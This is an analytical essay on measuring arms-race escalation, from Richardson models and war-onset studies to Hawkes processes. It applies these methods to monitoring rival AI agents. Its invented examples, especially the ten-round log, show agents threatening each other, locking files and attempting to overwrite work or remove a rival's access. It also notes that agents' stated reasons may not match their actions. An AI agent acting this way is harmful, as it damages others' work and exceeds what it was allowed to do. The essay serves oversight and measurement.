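These results need a good deal of caution. Rattinger estimated at least 1,080 equations and counted a reaction as real if it was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Even if no country had reacted to any other, about 54 equations would have passed that test by chance. He replied that he never ran more than three equations, differing only in their time lag, on the same set of figures. This limits how much he could search for a significant result within each set, but testing so many sets would still produce some by chance.

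The series were also very short. The missile-boat result rests on five observations per equation, and most of the Israeli change came in one step, when Israel's count of major ships rose from 6 in 1969 to 16 in 1970. A single batch of deliveries could have produced that. Another equation, which relates the size of Israel's army to that of Iraq's three years earlier, fits perfectly to two decimal places, but it has three adjustable numbers and only four observations.

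### Do countries arm for reasons of their own?

The poor results encouraged scholars who already thought the action-reaction account was wrong. Senghaas, for example, rejected it on the basis of research into the histories of individual weapons systems. According to Smith, the political scientist Nils Petter Gleditsch listed reaction to a rival as only one of many explanations for why countries acquire arms. Others included domestic interest groups, authoritarian rule, the duties of leading an alliance, long economic upswings and the pull of new technology.

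Michael Mihalka fitted a modified Richardson model to Arab and Israeli combat aircraft from 1949 to 1968. He found almost no reaction by either side to the other and attributed the build-up mainly to bureaucracies that add a little more each year. Rattinger objected that Mihalka had judged the strength of bureaucratic growth from a single number that combined it with another coefficient, so the number could be large even when the bureaucratic drive was weak. He also objected that Mihalka had treated the separate arms races before and after the 1956 war as one. Rattinger considered steady bureaucratic growth a plausible explanation for peacetime budgets, but much less plausible for the Middle Eastern arsenals, because they grew in jumps and belonged to countries that expected a war at any moment.

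Internal growth also can't be read off an equation because slow adjustment to a rival can look the same. Suppose a country wants exactly as many tanks as its rival, but factories and budgets allow it to close only a fifth of the gap each year. Its tanks this year will equal 0.8 times its own tanks last year plus 0.2 times its rival's. The rival sets the whole target, so it would be wrong to conclude from the 0.8 that the build-up is four-fifths internal. Rattinger shows that this kind of partial adjustment gives an equation of the same form as Richardson's. Smith points out that α can therefore stand for fatigue, the speed of adjustment or bureaucratic inertia, and the estimate is the same number in each case.

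*Arms Races: A Test of Two Models* (Hamblin, Hout and colleagues, 1977) tested Richardson's linear equations against a curved alternative on seven arms races. In the alternative, the side that is behind arms itself as an exponential function of the leader's arms, so each equal increase by the leader multiplies the follower's arms by the same factor. The leader responds by a power function, so a given percentage rise in the follower's arms always brings the same percentage response. The curved model generally did better. But both models assume that the parties react to each other, so comparing them doesn't help to settle whether reaction or internal growth drove the races.

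Smith's more general complaint is that nobody can test the Richardson model alone, because each test also depends on the chosen measure, time lag and form of equation. The measure could be spending, its logarithm, its share of national income or a count of warheads, and even the choice of exchange rate can change the result. If the test fails, any of these choices may be the cause. A worse problem is that a researcher can keep varying them until the expected result appears. Smith concludes that the evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type is limited.

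The record supports a weaker conclusion than Senghaas's, that yearly military totals rarely reveal a stable reaction. Governments may still have reacted to each other, and in some cases, such as Britain's two-navy rule, they plainly did.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Whether countries are in an arms race is a separate question from whether they go to war, since either can happen without the other. Richardson noted that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

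Wallace (1979) started the modern argument with *Arms Races and Escalation*. He took 99 serious disputes between major powers and checked whether both sides had been arming rapidly beforehand. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71. He concluded that arms races were at least an important early warning of war.

Wallace had measured a race by fitting a smooth curve to each country's spending and multiplying the two rates of increase. Critics pointed out that one side alone could produce a high score, because growth of 50 per cent and 2 per cent gives the same product as 10 per cent and 10 per cent. They also objected that he had split the world wars into many separate pairs of countries, which then supplied most of his evidence. Houweling and Siccama criticised the study in 1981, and Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried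 to replicate it with changes to the coding and the index. Diehl found that only 25 per cent of disputes preceded by a mutual build-up became wars, and that almost 77 per cent of the wars did not follow such a build-up.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tested the competing measures on the competing lists of disputes. She found a positive link between arming and war with every combination, and leaving out the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. In one of her comparisons, 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race became wars (26 per cent), against 17 of 204 without one (8 per cent). Disputes with an arms race were thus roughly three times as likely to become wars, a serious difference but much smaller than Wallace's 82 per cent against 4. Used as an alarm, this measure would have missed 17 of the 31 wars, and 39 of its 53 warnings would have been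 false.

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that a correlation could not settle the matter, and asked whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. An arms race might push leaders into war directly, or indirectly by strengthening the hawks at home. The link would be spurious if a quarrel, such as one over territory, led two countries both to arm and to fight. Most scholars now accept that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but they still disagree about whether the races cause wars or are a symptom of whatever does. Similarly, an operator cannot tell how much harm to expect from two software agents just by measuring how fast they are escalating.

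### What carries over to other rivals

Some of these difficulties, such as secret budgets and wars that cut the data series short, are specific to governments. Others would affect anyone analyzing records of two parties that may be reacting to each other.

Totals can conceal a race between particular types of weapon. Rattinger found the missile-boat contest only because he looked at types of ship separately. Two AI agents might similarly keep their overall activity steady while competing over one resource. But each extra category makes it more likely that an analyst will find a reaction by luck. The analyst should therefore choose the categories, the time lag and the form of the equation beforehand, then check the result on fresh data. Rattinger proposed testing his equations on data from after 1967 and 1973 for this reason. Fresh data is much easier to get with agents, because another hundred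 runs may take an afternoon.

Short records can also make a race look calmer than it is. Rattinger cites a proof by the economist Leonid Hurwicz that, with only four observations, the estimated carry-over from one period to the next can average as little as 73 per cent of its true value. Underestimating the carry-over makes damping look stronger than it is. The error shrinks with longer records and almost vanishes when the true carry-over is close to 1. In 1976 nobody had worked out whether short records of a runaway race produce a similar bias, though Rattinger thought it possible.

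Parties may also respond to a rival's increases but ignore its reductions. Richardson's equations don't allow for this, because in them a rival's cut of ten tanks has an equal and opposite effect to an increase of ten. Rattinger suggested adding a term that applies only when the rival has not increased its arms. If that term matters, an estimate made while both sides were building up is little help in predicting what would happen if one of them stopped.

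A reaction coefficient of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the danger of war is low. Israel's neighbours seemed to stop reacting to it after 1967, yet war broke out again in October 1973. Rattinger thought one possible explanation was that Egypt, Syria and probably Iraq had decided early on to go to war again, and took whatever weapons they could get regardless of what Israel did.

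## Turning agent logs into measurements

Before fitting Richardson's equations to a pair of AI agents, an analyst has to decide what x and y stand for, and a different choice can give a different answer, as it can with military spending. Richardson left the choice open. Smith points out that the parties could be countries, alliances or terrorists, and that they could react to each other over months or over centuries.

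### Parties, quantities and time steps

A party could be one running copy of a model, all copies of that model, or the whole team of agents working for one user. Usually the best choice is the group that shares a goal and a budget, because its members can respond on each other's behalf. Suppose an agent that sends two requests a second reacts to its rival by starting five copies of itself, each also sending two a second. The rate per copy hasn't changed, but the team's rate has risen from 2 to 12 requests a second. Grouping agents by model would be a mistake if copies of one model work for rival users, because it would put both sides in one party. In a race between software versions, the party is the developer and its successive agents.

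The log should record each copy of an agent separately, along with its user, its model and the agent that started it, because nobody can split a total afterwards.

The analyst also has to choose between measuring effort (such as money or computing time), capability (such as permissions, servers or working attack scripts) and the hostility of what the agents do. One can be high while another is low. Smith notes that military spending is an input, and that some countries get more capability from it than others. Similarly, an agent that reuses an old attack script may do a lot of damage with almost no money or computing time.

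Any measured quantity should be able to fall as well as rise. A running total of hostile acts can only go up, so two agents' totals will rise together even if neither agent changes its behavior.

A time step that is too long can hide conflict. Schrodt and Gerner (2000), in *Analyzing International Event Data*, give the example of a month with two weeks of conflict followed by two weeks of reconciliation. The monthly total could come out close to zero, as if nothing had happened. The step should also be shorter than the time an agent takes to respond, or the act and the response will fall into the same step and their order will be lost. But very short steps leave a series that is mostly zeros.

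For agents that take turns, one turn is a natural time step. For agents that act continuously, one second may be suitable. A race between versions has one data point per release. If the log records exact times, the analyst can try several step lengths.

### Severity scales

Effort is usually logged as a number, but hostility has to be converted into one. A severity scale does this by ranking actions from cooperative to destructive. International relations researchers developed such scales to turn news reports into data, and researchers now score war games between language models in a similar way.

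The first task is to decide what counts as an act. Schrodt and Gerner define an event as something a sentence can describe with an actor, a transitive verb and a target, as in "Syria accused Israel". Coders disagree about announcements with no target, such as Iraq saying it will pump more oil. An agent that uses up all the memory on a shared machine raises the same problem. It seems best to count any act that affects the other agent, even if it was aimed at no one, because the other agent may still react.

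In *A Conflict-Cooperation Scale for WEIS Events Data*, Goldstein (1992) had a small panel of international relations faculty rate the types of event in the World Event/Interaction Survey, a collection of reported acts between countries. The ratings, which *Goldstein Scale for WEIS Data* lists in full, run from −10 for a military attack to 8.3 for military aid. An ultimatum scores −6.9, criticism −2.2 and praise 3.4. Adding up each month's scores gives a monthly series, but three acts of praise then cancel out a military attack. It is safer to total hostile and helpful acts in separate columns and subtract one from the other only if the analysis calls for it.

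To build a scale for agents, an analyst could collect the actions that occur in trial runs and group them by their effect on the other agent. Software has an advantage here because the harm is often measurable. In this invented scale for two agents working on the same program, the weight is the number of minutes of work that the other agent typically loses:

| Rank | Act | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
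| 0 | Works without affecting the other agent | 0 |
| 1 | Complains or asks it to stop | 1 |
| 2 | Threatens it | 2 |
| 3 | Locks a file that it needs | 5 |
| 4 | Overwrites its work | 20 |
| 5 | Removes its access | 60 |

Moving up one rank can add one minute or forty, so averaging the ranks makes little sense. Scales that rank events between countries can also have uneven steps. *Event Data Coding Systems* (2000) gives the weights for an older 15-rank scale by Azar and Sloan. The top four ranks have weights of 44, 50, 65 and 102, so the last step, to full-scale war, is about six times as large as the step from rank 12 to rank 13.

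Schrodt and Gerner report a standing joke about the expert-chosen weights in the Azar–Sloan scale, that "3 riots equals a nuclear war". They also question whether the same weights should apply to Israel and Lebanon, where military exchanges were common, and to the United States and the Soviet Union, where they hardly ever happened. An act's meaning can also depend on its circumstances. Locking a file does no harm if nobody else needs it, so the scale above specifies a file that the other agent needs.

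The exact weights may matter less than one would expect. Schrodt and Gerner used several scoring methods to sort months of Middle Eastern history into phases of conflict. Goldstein's weights put 85.6 per cent of the months in the right phase, while counting all events, friendly or hostile, got 94.4 per cent. All the scores are inflated, since even shuffled data scored about 60 per cent. Counting all events may also work less well on agent logs, because news coverage increases when there is trouble, whereas agents cooperating closely might generate as many log entries as agents that are fighting. Still, an analyst who finds a race with one set of weights should check whether it also appears in a plain count of hostile acts.

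### Checking the raters

Someone, or some model, has to assign each act to a rank. To check the scale, two people can rate the same sample separately. The share of acts on which they agree is misleading if most acts are harmless, so analysts often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Here p is the share of acts on which the raters agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each rater calls 90 per cent of acts harmless and 10 per cent hostile. They would agree on 82 per cent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 88 per cent, κ is only 0.33. For a scale with several ranks, weighted kappa penalises confusing ranks 1 and 5 more than confusing ranks 1 and 2.

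Language models can rate far more acts than people can. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing a model's ratings against a representative sample of human ratings, and repeating the test whenever the task, the connections between the agents, the underlying models or the rating model changes.

People and programs also make different mistakes. Schrodt and Gerner found that human coders mostly confused similar categories or missed events, while their software occasionally made absurd errors, such as recording a use of force when an ambassador "blasted" a policy. A keyword search of agent logs could make the same error with "kill", which is an ordinary word for stopping a program. A language model is less likely to make this mistake because it processes the whole sentence.

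An analyst who knows a rater's error rates can correct its totals. Suppose a rater catches 80 per cent of hostile acts but also labels 5 per cent of harmless acts as hostile. In a log of 1,000 acts, 50 of them hostile, it would label about 87.5 as hostile: 40 real ones and 47.5 false alarms. To recover the true number, the analyst subtracts 5 per cent of 1,000 from 87.5 and divides by 0.75, the difference between the two rates, which gives 50. The correction doesn't identify which acts were hostile.

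Raters can also make one agent seem to react to the other when it hasn't. A rater who has just read that B deleted A's work may judge A's next message more harshly, and A will then seem to escalate whenever B does. To prevent this, raters should see the acts in shuffled order, without the agents' names or the rival's previous move. They may still need some facts, such as whether the other agent needed a locked file.

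### What the logs must contain

An analyst needs to know when each act happened and what each agent could see at the time. If B locked a file at 10:00:05 and A first learned of it at 10:00:30, nothing A did in between was a response to the lock. The log should therefore keep everything each agent received, including messages, error reports and the results of its own checks. Clocks on two machines can differ by more than an agent's response time, so it also helps if a shared server numbers events in the order they arrive.

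The log should also include failed attempts. An agent that tries twenty times to delete its rival's files and is refused each time has done no damage, but its behaviour is clearly hostile. Similarly, stock exchanges' message records include failed attempts to trade, because completed trades show only who won.

Even a detailed log can miss hostile acts. It may record that an agent ran a script but not the fifty deletions inside it. Schrodt and Gerner describe a way to estimate how many acts are missing by comparing two independent records. Suppose the agents' own log contains 80 hostile acts, the file server's log contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The estimated total is 80 × 60/48 = 100. The two logs together contain 92 different acts, so about eight are missing from both. If both logs tend to miss the same kinds of act, the true total is higher than this estimate.

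Many agents also record reasons for their actions. These are worth keeping, but they are weak evidence of cause. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent's explanation may be plausible without reflecting the computation that produced the action, and that agents sometimes act inconsistently with their stated reasoning. If A writes that it locked a file because B did, that is a good reason to test whether A would have locked it anyway. A may also be reacting to B without mentioning B.

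Finally, the log should record each agent's instructions, tools, model version and spending limits. Reid and colleagues point out that rewording an agent's instructions or adding a tool means, in effect, testing a different agent. Without a record of the limits, an agent that has hit its spending cap looks like one that has stopped escalating.

### Growth, speed and acceleration

War researchers usually identify a build-up by a growth rule. A typical rule might require both sides to raise military spending by at least 8 per cent in each of three consecutive years.

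Nioutsikos and colleagues use a threshold that depends on the rivalry. They divide Greek and Turkish history into periods of greater and lesser hostility, and look for years in which each country's spending grew faster than its own average for the period. They count a three-year window as a mutual build-up if both countries did so in most of its years, and repeat this with five-year windows. The threshold filters out routine growth, but two countries that each increased spending by exactly 20 per cent every year would never qualify, because no year would be above average. For agents, a run without the rival would give a better baseline.

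The results depend heavily on the rule. Nioutsikos and colleagues study 1866 to 1924, a period with three wars between the two countries. They find only one mutual build-up in total spending, from 1910 to 1913, and hardly any in spending per soldier. When they count any general increase, they find three clusters.

Richardson also distinguished an arms race's speed from its acceleration. Speed is how much a party's level rises in each step, and acceleration is how much that speed changes from one step to the next. He regarded a race as dangerous when it was speeding up. For example, if the two agents competing for server slots both start from zero, their rates after each of the first five minutes are 1.65, 2.75, 3.49, 3.99 and 4.32 requests a second, and they eventually settle at 5. The typical rule would flag a build-up because the rates grow by at least 8 per cent every minute, even though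 each rise is smaller than the one before.

With reaction coefficients of 1.2 instead of 0.6, the rates are 2.21, 4.92, 8.22, 12.26 and 17.18. Each rise is larger than the last, but percentage growth falls from over 120 per cent to 40 per cent. Acceleration therefore has to be measured in requests per second, not in percentages. *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* compares two measures of arms races, one of them devised by Michael Horn. Horn's measure requires percentage growth to be higher in the second half of a period than in the first, so this runaway pair would not qualify as an arms race.

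Acceleration is harder to measure than speed because calculating it takes three readings instead of two. If the readings have independent errors of the same size, the typical error in the acceleration is about 2.4 times the error in one reading. Comparing the average speed in the first and second halves of a run is more reliable than comparing single steps.

### A ten-round log

In this invented log, two agents work on the same program. Locks expire after five minutes, and the server does not let either agent overwrite the other's files or remove its access. The numbers, taken from the scale above, are the minutes the other agent lost, or would have lost if a failed attempt had succeeded.

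| Round | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks B to leave the settings file alone (1) | Works on its own file (0) |
| 2 | Repeats the request (1) | Asks A to wait (1) |
| 3 | Threatens to lock the file (2) | Asks A to wait again (1) |
| 4 | Locks the file (5) | Threatens to lock the tests (2) |
| 5 | Locks a second file (5) | Locks the tests (5) |
| 6 | Locks a third file (5) | Locks a second file (5) |
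| 7 | Tries to overwrite the tests (20, fails) | Locks a third file (5) |
| 8 | Locks a fourth file (5) | Tries to overwrite A's code (20, fails) |
| 9 | Tries to overwrite the tests (20, fails) | Tries to overwrite A's code (20, fails) |
| 10 | Tries to remove B's access (60, fails) | Tries to overwrite A's code (20, fails) |

Adding up the minutes for each pair of rounds gives two series for attempted harm. Counting failed attempts as zero gives two more for the harm actually done:

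| Rounds | A, attempted | B, attempted | A, done | B, done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3–4 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 5–6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 7–8 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 9–10 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

If the rule requires harm by both agents to grow by at least 8 per cent in three consecutive steps, attempted harm meets it easily. Harm done rises for only two steps and then disappears, so by that measure there is no build-up. Both codings are reasonable. Attempted harm is the better guide to what would happen if someone loosened the server's permissions, while harm done measures the damage so far.

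When attempts are scored in minutes, both agents accelerate, with A's attempted harm rising by 8 over the first two steps and by 70 over the last two. Scoring by rank reverses this result. A's totals become 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and B's become 1, 3, 6, 7 and 8, so both rise more slowly in the second half of the log than in the first.

The time step can also change the result. Measured round by round, neither agent's attempted harm grows three times in a row, so the same rule detects no build-up.

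## Separating reaction from other causes of joint growth

Both agents in the ten-round log attempted more and more harm, and each seemed to respond to the other. This could be an arms race, but both agents may have been running out of time, or any copy of their model may turn to locks and deletions after a few refused requests, no matter who refuses them. An analyst has to consider at least five other explanations before calling it an arms race.

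| Cause | What it leaves in the log | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the rival | Each side's rises follow the other's | Hold the rival still: growth slows or stops |
| Internal growth | Growth continues through the rival's pauses | Hold the rival still: growth continues |
| Shared outside cause | Both sides, and often bystanders, change together | Hold the outside cause fixed |
| Shared model | Both sides do the same things at the same stage | Run the copies apart, or use a different model for one side |
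| Known deadline | Growth depends on the time remaining | Move the deadline |
| Routine work | The other side rarely answers | Read the acts and find out what they were for |

Internal growth and deadlines are easy to confuse because neither depends on the rival. If the analyst postpones the deadline by an hour and the agent's final burst of activity also comes an hour later, the deadline caused the burst.

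An outside cause often affects agents that have no part in the contest. When a server slows down, requests time out and every agent on it retries, so it is useful to check whether a bystander's log shows the same rise. As with the Granger tests on military budgets, knowing which rival's requests rose first doesn't establish that the other reacted to it, because the slowdown may have reached one agent first.

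Two copies of a model can seem to be reacting to each other when they only share a habit. Suppose the model tends to send a threat after its fifth refused request. If both copies meet the same refusals, they will threaten each other at about the same time, and the log will look like an exchange of threats.

An analyst who has logs from many sessions of the same task can easily check for several of these causes at once. The analyst pairs agent A from one session with agent B from another, so that the two never met, and measures how closely their levels move together. If real pairs have a correlation of 0.90 and mismatched pairs 0.85, the task, the deadline and the model can account for most of the resemblance. The rest could come from reaction or from events peculiar to one session, such as a slow server.

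### Experiments that states can't run

An experimenter can save a session at minute five, restart it a hundred times from that point, and change one thing in half of the restarts. All the restarts share the same task, deadline, models and history, so any difference between the two halves that is too large to be due to chance comes from the change.

In a held-rival test, a script replaces B and holds its behaviour at several fixed levels in turn. This measures A's settled response, which is how much higher A settles for each extra unit from B. Some runs should start with A high and others with A low. If A's final level depends on where it started, a single number can't describe its response.

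Hostility is harder to hold steady than a request rate. If B is a script that locks one file a minute regardless of what A writes to it, a language model in A's role may react to B's odd unresponsiveness. One remedy is to let a model write B's messages while the script decides what B does.

The experimenter can also replace B with a passive rival that does B's ordinary work but never competes or retaliates. A's buildup against this rival roughly measures A's internal growth. But A may build up less because nothing provokes it, or more because nothing deters it. If it builds up more, the live rival was deterring A, which is the opposite of what Richardson's positive reaction coefficient describes.

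In a replay test, A faces a recording of B from an earlier session, which does not respond to A. Suppose B escalated in the third minute of one recording and in the eighth minute of another. A is reacting to B if it escalates shortly after B in both cases, but not if it escalates in the sixth minute whichever recording it gets.

A replay can also help measure the gain of the whole loop. The experimenter gives A the same extra work twice, once against a recording of its rival and once against the live rival. A's settled rate rises 1/(1 − loop gain) times as much against the live rival as against the recording, so an experimenter who measured a ratio of 1.56 in the server pair could calculate a loop gain of 0.36. With a loop gain above 1, the live pair would never settle, so the ratio could not be calculated.

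However, once A acts differently than it did in the original session, B's recorded replies stop making sense, and a recorded lock may apply to a file that no longer exists. Replays therefore work better for request rates and bids than for conversations.

In a provocation test, the experimenter runs both agents live and adds one hostile act at a random moment, such as a file lock that appears to come from B. The experimenter then compares A's behaviour with its behaviour at the same stage of sessions without the provocation. Because the timing is random, an approaching deadline or a slow server can't explain a consistent difference.

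Whether the response fades or grows matters as well as its size. In the server pair, a one-off jump of one request a second in B's rate raises A's rate by at most 0.24 requests a second, about 70 seconds later, and the effect then fades. If both reaction coefficients are 1.2 instead of 0.6, the same jump leaves A's rate 1.4 requests a second above normal after five minutes, and the excess doubles every three and a half minutes. Because a provocation can start a real race, it is better to test a copy of the system than the original.

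### Error margins on the loop gain

Suppose held-rival tests give a settled response of 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B. The loop gain is their product, 0.72, which is below 1, so the pair should settle. If A's response were 1.2 instead, the loop gain would be 1.08 and the race would keep escalating.

These estimates come from a limited number of runs, and language models rarely behave identically twice. Say the experimenter runs each agent 20 times, ten with the rival held at 2 requests a second and ten with it held at 4, and the agent's settled rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.67. Each settled response then has a standard error of 0.15. If a and b are the two responses, the standard error of the loop gain is approximately:

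SE(ab) = √[(b × SE(a))² + (a × SE(b))²]

This gives 0.18 for the pair with a loop gain of 0.72 and 0.225 for the pair with 1.08. A 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors either way:

| Settled responses | Loop gain | 95 per cent range | Runs per agent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.37 to 1.07 | about 65 |
| 1.2 and 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.64 to 1.52 | about 1,240 |

Both ranges include 1, so 20 runs per agent are too few to show whether either pair will settle. The last column gives the number of runs needed for an 80 per cent chance of excluding 1. It is much larger for the second pair because 1.08 is close to 1, and halving the error takes four times as many runs.

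Spacing the held levels further apart reduces the number of runs needed. Holding the rival at 1 and 5 requests a second instead of 2 and 4 halves the error, so 310 runs give the same precision as 1,240. This works only if the agent's response is a straight line over the wider range. The runs also have to be separate sessions rather than many rounds of one session, because anything peculiar to a session affects all its rounds.

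Sometimes the exact loop gain isn't worth measuring. If both agents in a pair have damping of 1 per minute and the loop gain is 1.08, a disturbance takes about 18 minutes to double. In a ten-minute session that pair would behave much like one with a loop gain of 0.98, and an operator would probably want to damp both pairs.

### When nobody can rerun the log

After an incident, an analyst may have nothing but a list of the times at which hostile acts occurred. A Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, is a model for such lists in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Its early uses included earthquakes and their aftershocks. The expected rate of events at time t is:

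λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate, and the sum covers every event before t, with tᵢ the time of event i. The kernel φ(u) is the amount an event adds to the rate after a delay u. A common choice is φ(u) = (n/τ)e^(−u/τ), which fades over a memory time τ.

The total area under the kernel is the branching ratio, n, the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. Suppose the background rate, μ, is 2 hostile acts an hour and n is 0.75. Each background act triggers an average of 0.75 further acts, those trigger 0.56, and so on, for a total of 3 further acts. The overall rate is therefore μ/(1 − n), or 8 acts an hour, of which three-quarters are triggered. If n is 1 or more, the average rate never settles.

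Modelling a log of two agents takes four branching ratios, because each agent's acts can trigger more acts by itself or by the other. *Hawkes process with a diffusion-driven baseline* (Sadeler Perrin, Bonnet and colleagues, 2025) sets out the model for any number of parties. As with a group of Richardson's racers, the analyst puts the ratios in a square table and finds its eigenvalues. The process is stable if the largest eigenvalue is below 1.

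For example, suppose each act triggers 0.3 more acts by the same agent and 0.5 by the other. The largest eigenvalue is 0.8. If B's rate were held steady, each extra act by B would add 0.5/(1 − 0.3), or 0.71, acts by A. B responds to A equally, so squaring this settled response gives a loop gain of 0.51.

If an analyst pooled the two agents' acts into one list, the branching ratio would be 0.8. But it would also be 0.8 if each agent's acts triggered only more of its own, and then there would be no race. So the analyst needs a separate list for each agent. These models also leave out deterrence, because in them an event can only raise the rate of later events.

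### The dispute over markets

The longest debate about whether branching ratios can be trusted concerns financial markets. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) studied 24 million price changes in a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They found that the branching ratio rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to over 0.7 from 2007. On this estimate, most price changes in the later years were responses to earlier price changes rather than to news.

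Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, analysed the same contract and found a ratio close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. They used two-month periods and a slowly fading kernel to pick up responses that took hours or days, whereas the earlier study had used windows of 10 to 30 minutes and a quickly fading kernel. They also simulated a market with a ratio of exactly 1 in which the fastest reactions sped up over the years. When they analysed it in 30-minute windows, the estimated ratio was below 1 and seemed to rise, much as in the 2012 study. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), a review, agrees that the quickly fading kernel biased the first estimate.

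But long periods bring a different problem, which is that the background rate may change. A simple method of estimating n shows why this matters. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) uses a formula from Hardiman and Bouchaud that needs only the number of events in equal stretches of time:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance)

If the events are independent and their rate is constant, the variance equals the mean and n is zero. Suppose the events are still independent, but half the hours belong to quiet days that average 5 events an hour and half to busy days that average 15. The hourly counts then have a mean of 10 and a variance of 35, so the formula gives n = 0.47, although no event has triggered another. Counting in ten-hour stretches gives a mean of 100 and a variance of 2,600, and n rises to 0.80. The bankruptcy study removes slow changes from its data before using the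 formula, because the economic cycle might have caused them.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, raised this objection to Hardiman and colleagues' result. They simulated price changes at random times, matching the average number for each trading day to the actual count, so that no event triggered any other. The standard fit still gave a branching ratio of about 1. In another simulation, they joined two stretches, each with a true ratio of 0.5, whose background rates differed by 40 per cent, and the estimate was 0.9. The usual check of the model's fit did not reveal the error.

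News can have the same effect. On 18 September 2007 the US central bank announced an interest rate of 4.75 per cent when investors had expected 5 per cent, and trading surged. Hardiman and colleagues corrected for the usual rise and fall of trading over a day, but that correction can't remove a surge on a single afternoon, so their method would treat much of it as feedback.

The way a computer records events can make independent events look like reactions to each other. In one of Filimonov and Sornette's simulations, independent events were recorded in one-second bundles, but the analysis treated their timestamps as accurate to the millisecond. It estimated a branching ratio of 0.86, when the true value was zero. Agent logs that save events in batches could mislead an analyst in the same way.

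Later work let the background vary and used a statistical criterion to decide how much. *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019) used this method and firmly rejected a ratio of 1. *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates* (Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette, 2021) found that assuming a constant background makes little difference over periods of up to two hours but can add as much as 0.3 to the estimated ratio over several days. According to *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024), earthquake researchers had also found that ignoring differences in background activity between regions pushed the ratio towards 1.

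The simulations show convincingly that a ratio near 1 can be spurious, but they don't establish the market's true ratio. A background flexible enough to follow every fluctuation in the data will also absorb some real feedback, so the estimated ratio depends partly on how quickly the analyst lets the background change. All the replies to Hardiman and colleagues also share an author, Sornette.

In *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, Sornette (2026) simulated records with a ratio of 0.65 except during a short runaway episode, when it was 1.35. A model with one constant ratio, fitted to these records, typically gave an estimate of 0.96, so it missed the runaway episode and made the calm periods look nearly critical. This problem seems especially relevant to agents, which may cooperate for hours and then fight for a few minutes.

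Sornette instead looks for a temporary rise in n and compares that explanation with a temporary rise in the background. In simulations where an outside surge was the only cause, the method wrongly reported a runaway less than 1 per cent of the time. How easily it detects a real runaway depends on (n − 1) multiplied by the square root of the number of events that could trigger others. An episode with an n of 1.35 and 100 such events is about as detectable as one with an n of 1.1 and 1,225. If the analyst assumes the wrong memory time, an outside surge can look like a runaway. For agents, the analyst could estimate the memory time by running a provocation test on a copy and measuring how long the effect of one act lasts.

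Another advantage of agent logs over market data is that an operator can record many of the outside causes. Sadeler Perrin and colleagues let the background depend on a measured outside quantity and provide tests of whether that quantity matters. In their example, the quantity is an animal's position, and a brain cell fires when the animal is in a particular place. For agents, it could be the load on a server or the time left before a deadline.

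### The Wikipedia bots that were mostly not fighting

None of these methods helps if the events weren't hostile. The best-known case involves Wikipedia's bots, programs that make routine edits such as repairing links. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) studied 13 language editions over the encyclopedia's first ten years and measured disagreement by counting reverts, edits that undo someone else's change by restoring an earlier version of the page.

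Over the ten years, bots on the English edition reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while humans reverted other humans about 3 times each. Bots on the Portuguese edition averaged 185 reverts of other bots, and those on the German edition averaged 24. In 46 per cent of the English bot pairs with any reverts, each bot had reverted the other, compared with 9 per cent of human pairs. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots could carry on "sterile 'fights'" for years.

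They did point out that bots make far more edits than people. Only about 0.2 per cent of English bots' edits reverted other bots, while about 8 per cent of human edits reverted other humans. They also traced most of the disagreement to bots that maintained links between language editions, and suggested that differences in naming rules might be the cause.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, doubted that reverts between Wikipedia bots were fights. They collected 924,945 of these reverts, made in seven language editions from 2001 to 2016, including 561,936 in articles. Half of the article reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit, and in 93.9 per cent of cases, the bot whose edit had been undone never reverted the other bot on that page.

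They then investigated individual cases to see what the bots had been doing. In one, a human editor had renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States by putting spaces around the dash. A bot called Xqbot updated an old title so that it led to the new one. Months later another editor removed the spaces, and a bot called DarknessBot changed the old title back. This restored the earlier text, so it counted as a revert. But the two bots were running the same code to do the same job, and any disagreement was between the two editors.

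Geiger and Halfaker used such cases to write more than 60 rules for sorting reverts by the short descriptions that bots leave with their edits. They checked the rules by inspecting random samples of the edits. Repairing redirects like this one and maintaining links between languages accounted for 95.8 per cent of the article reverts. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that genuine conflict accounted for no more than 4 per cent, with a best estimate of about 0.5 per cent.

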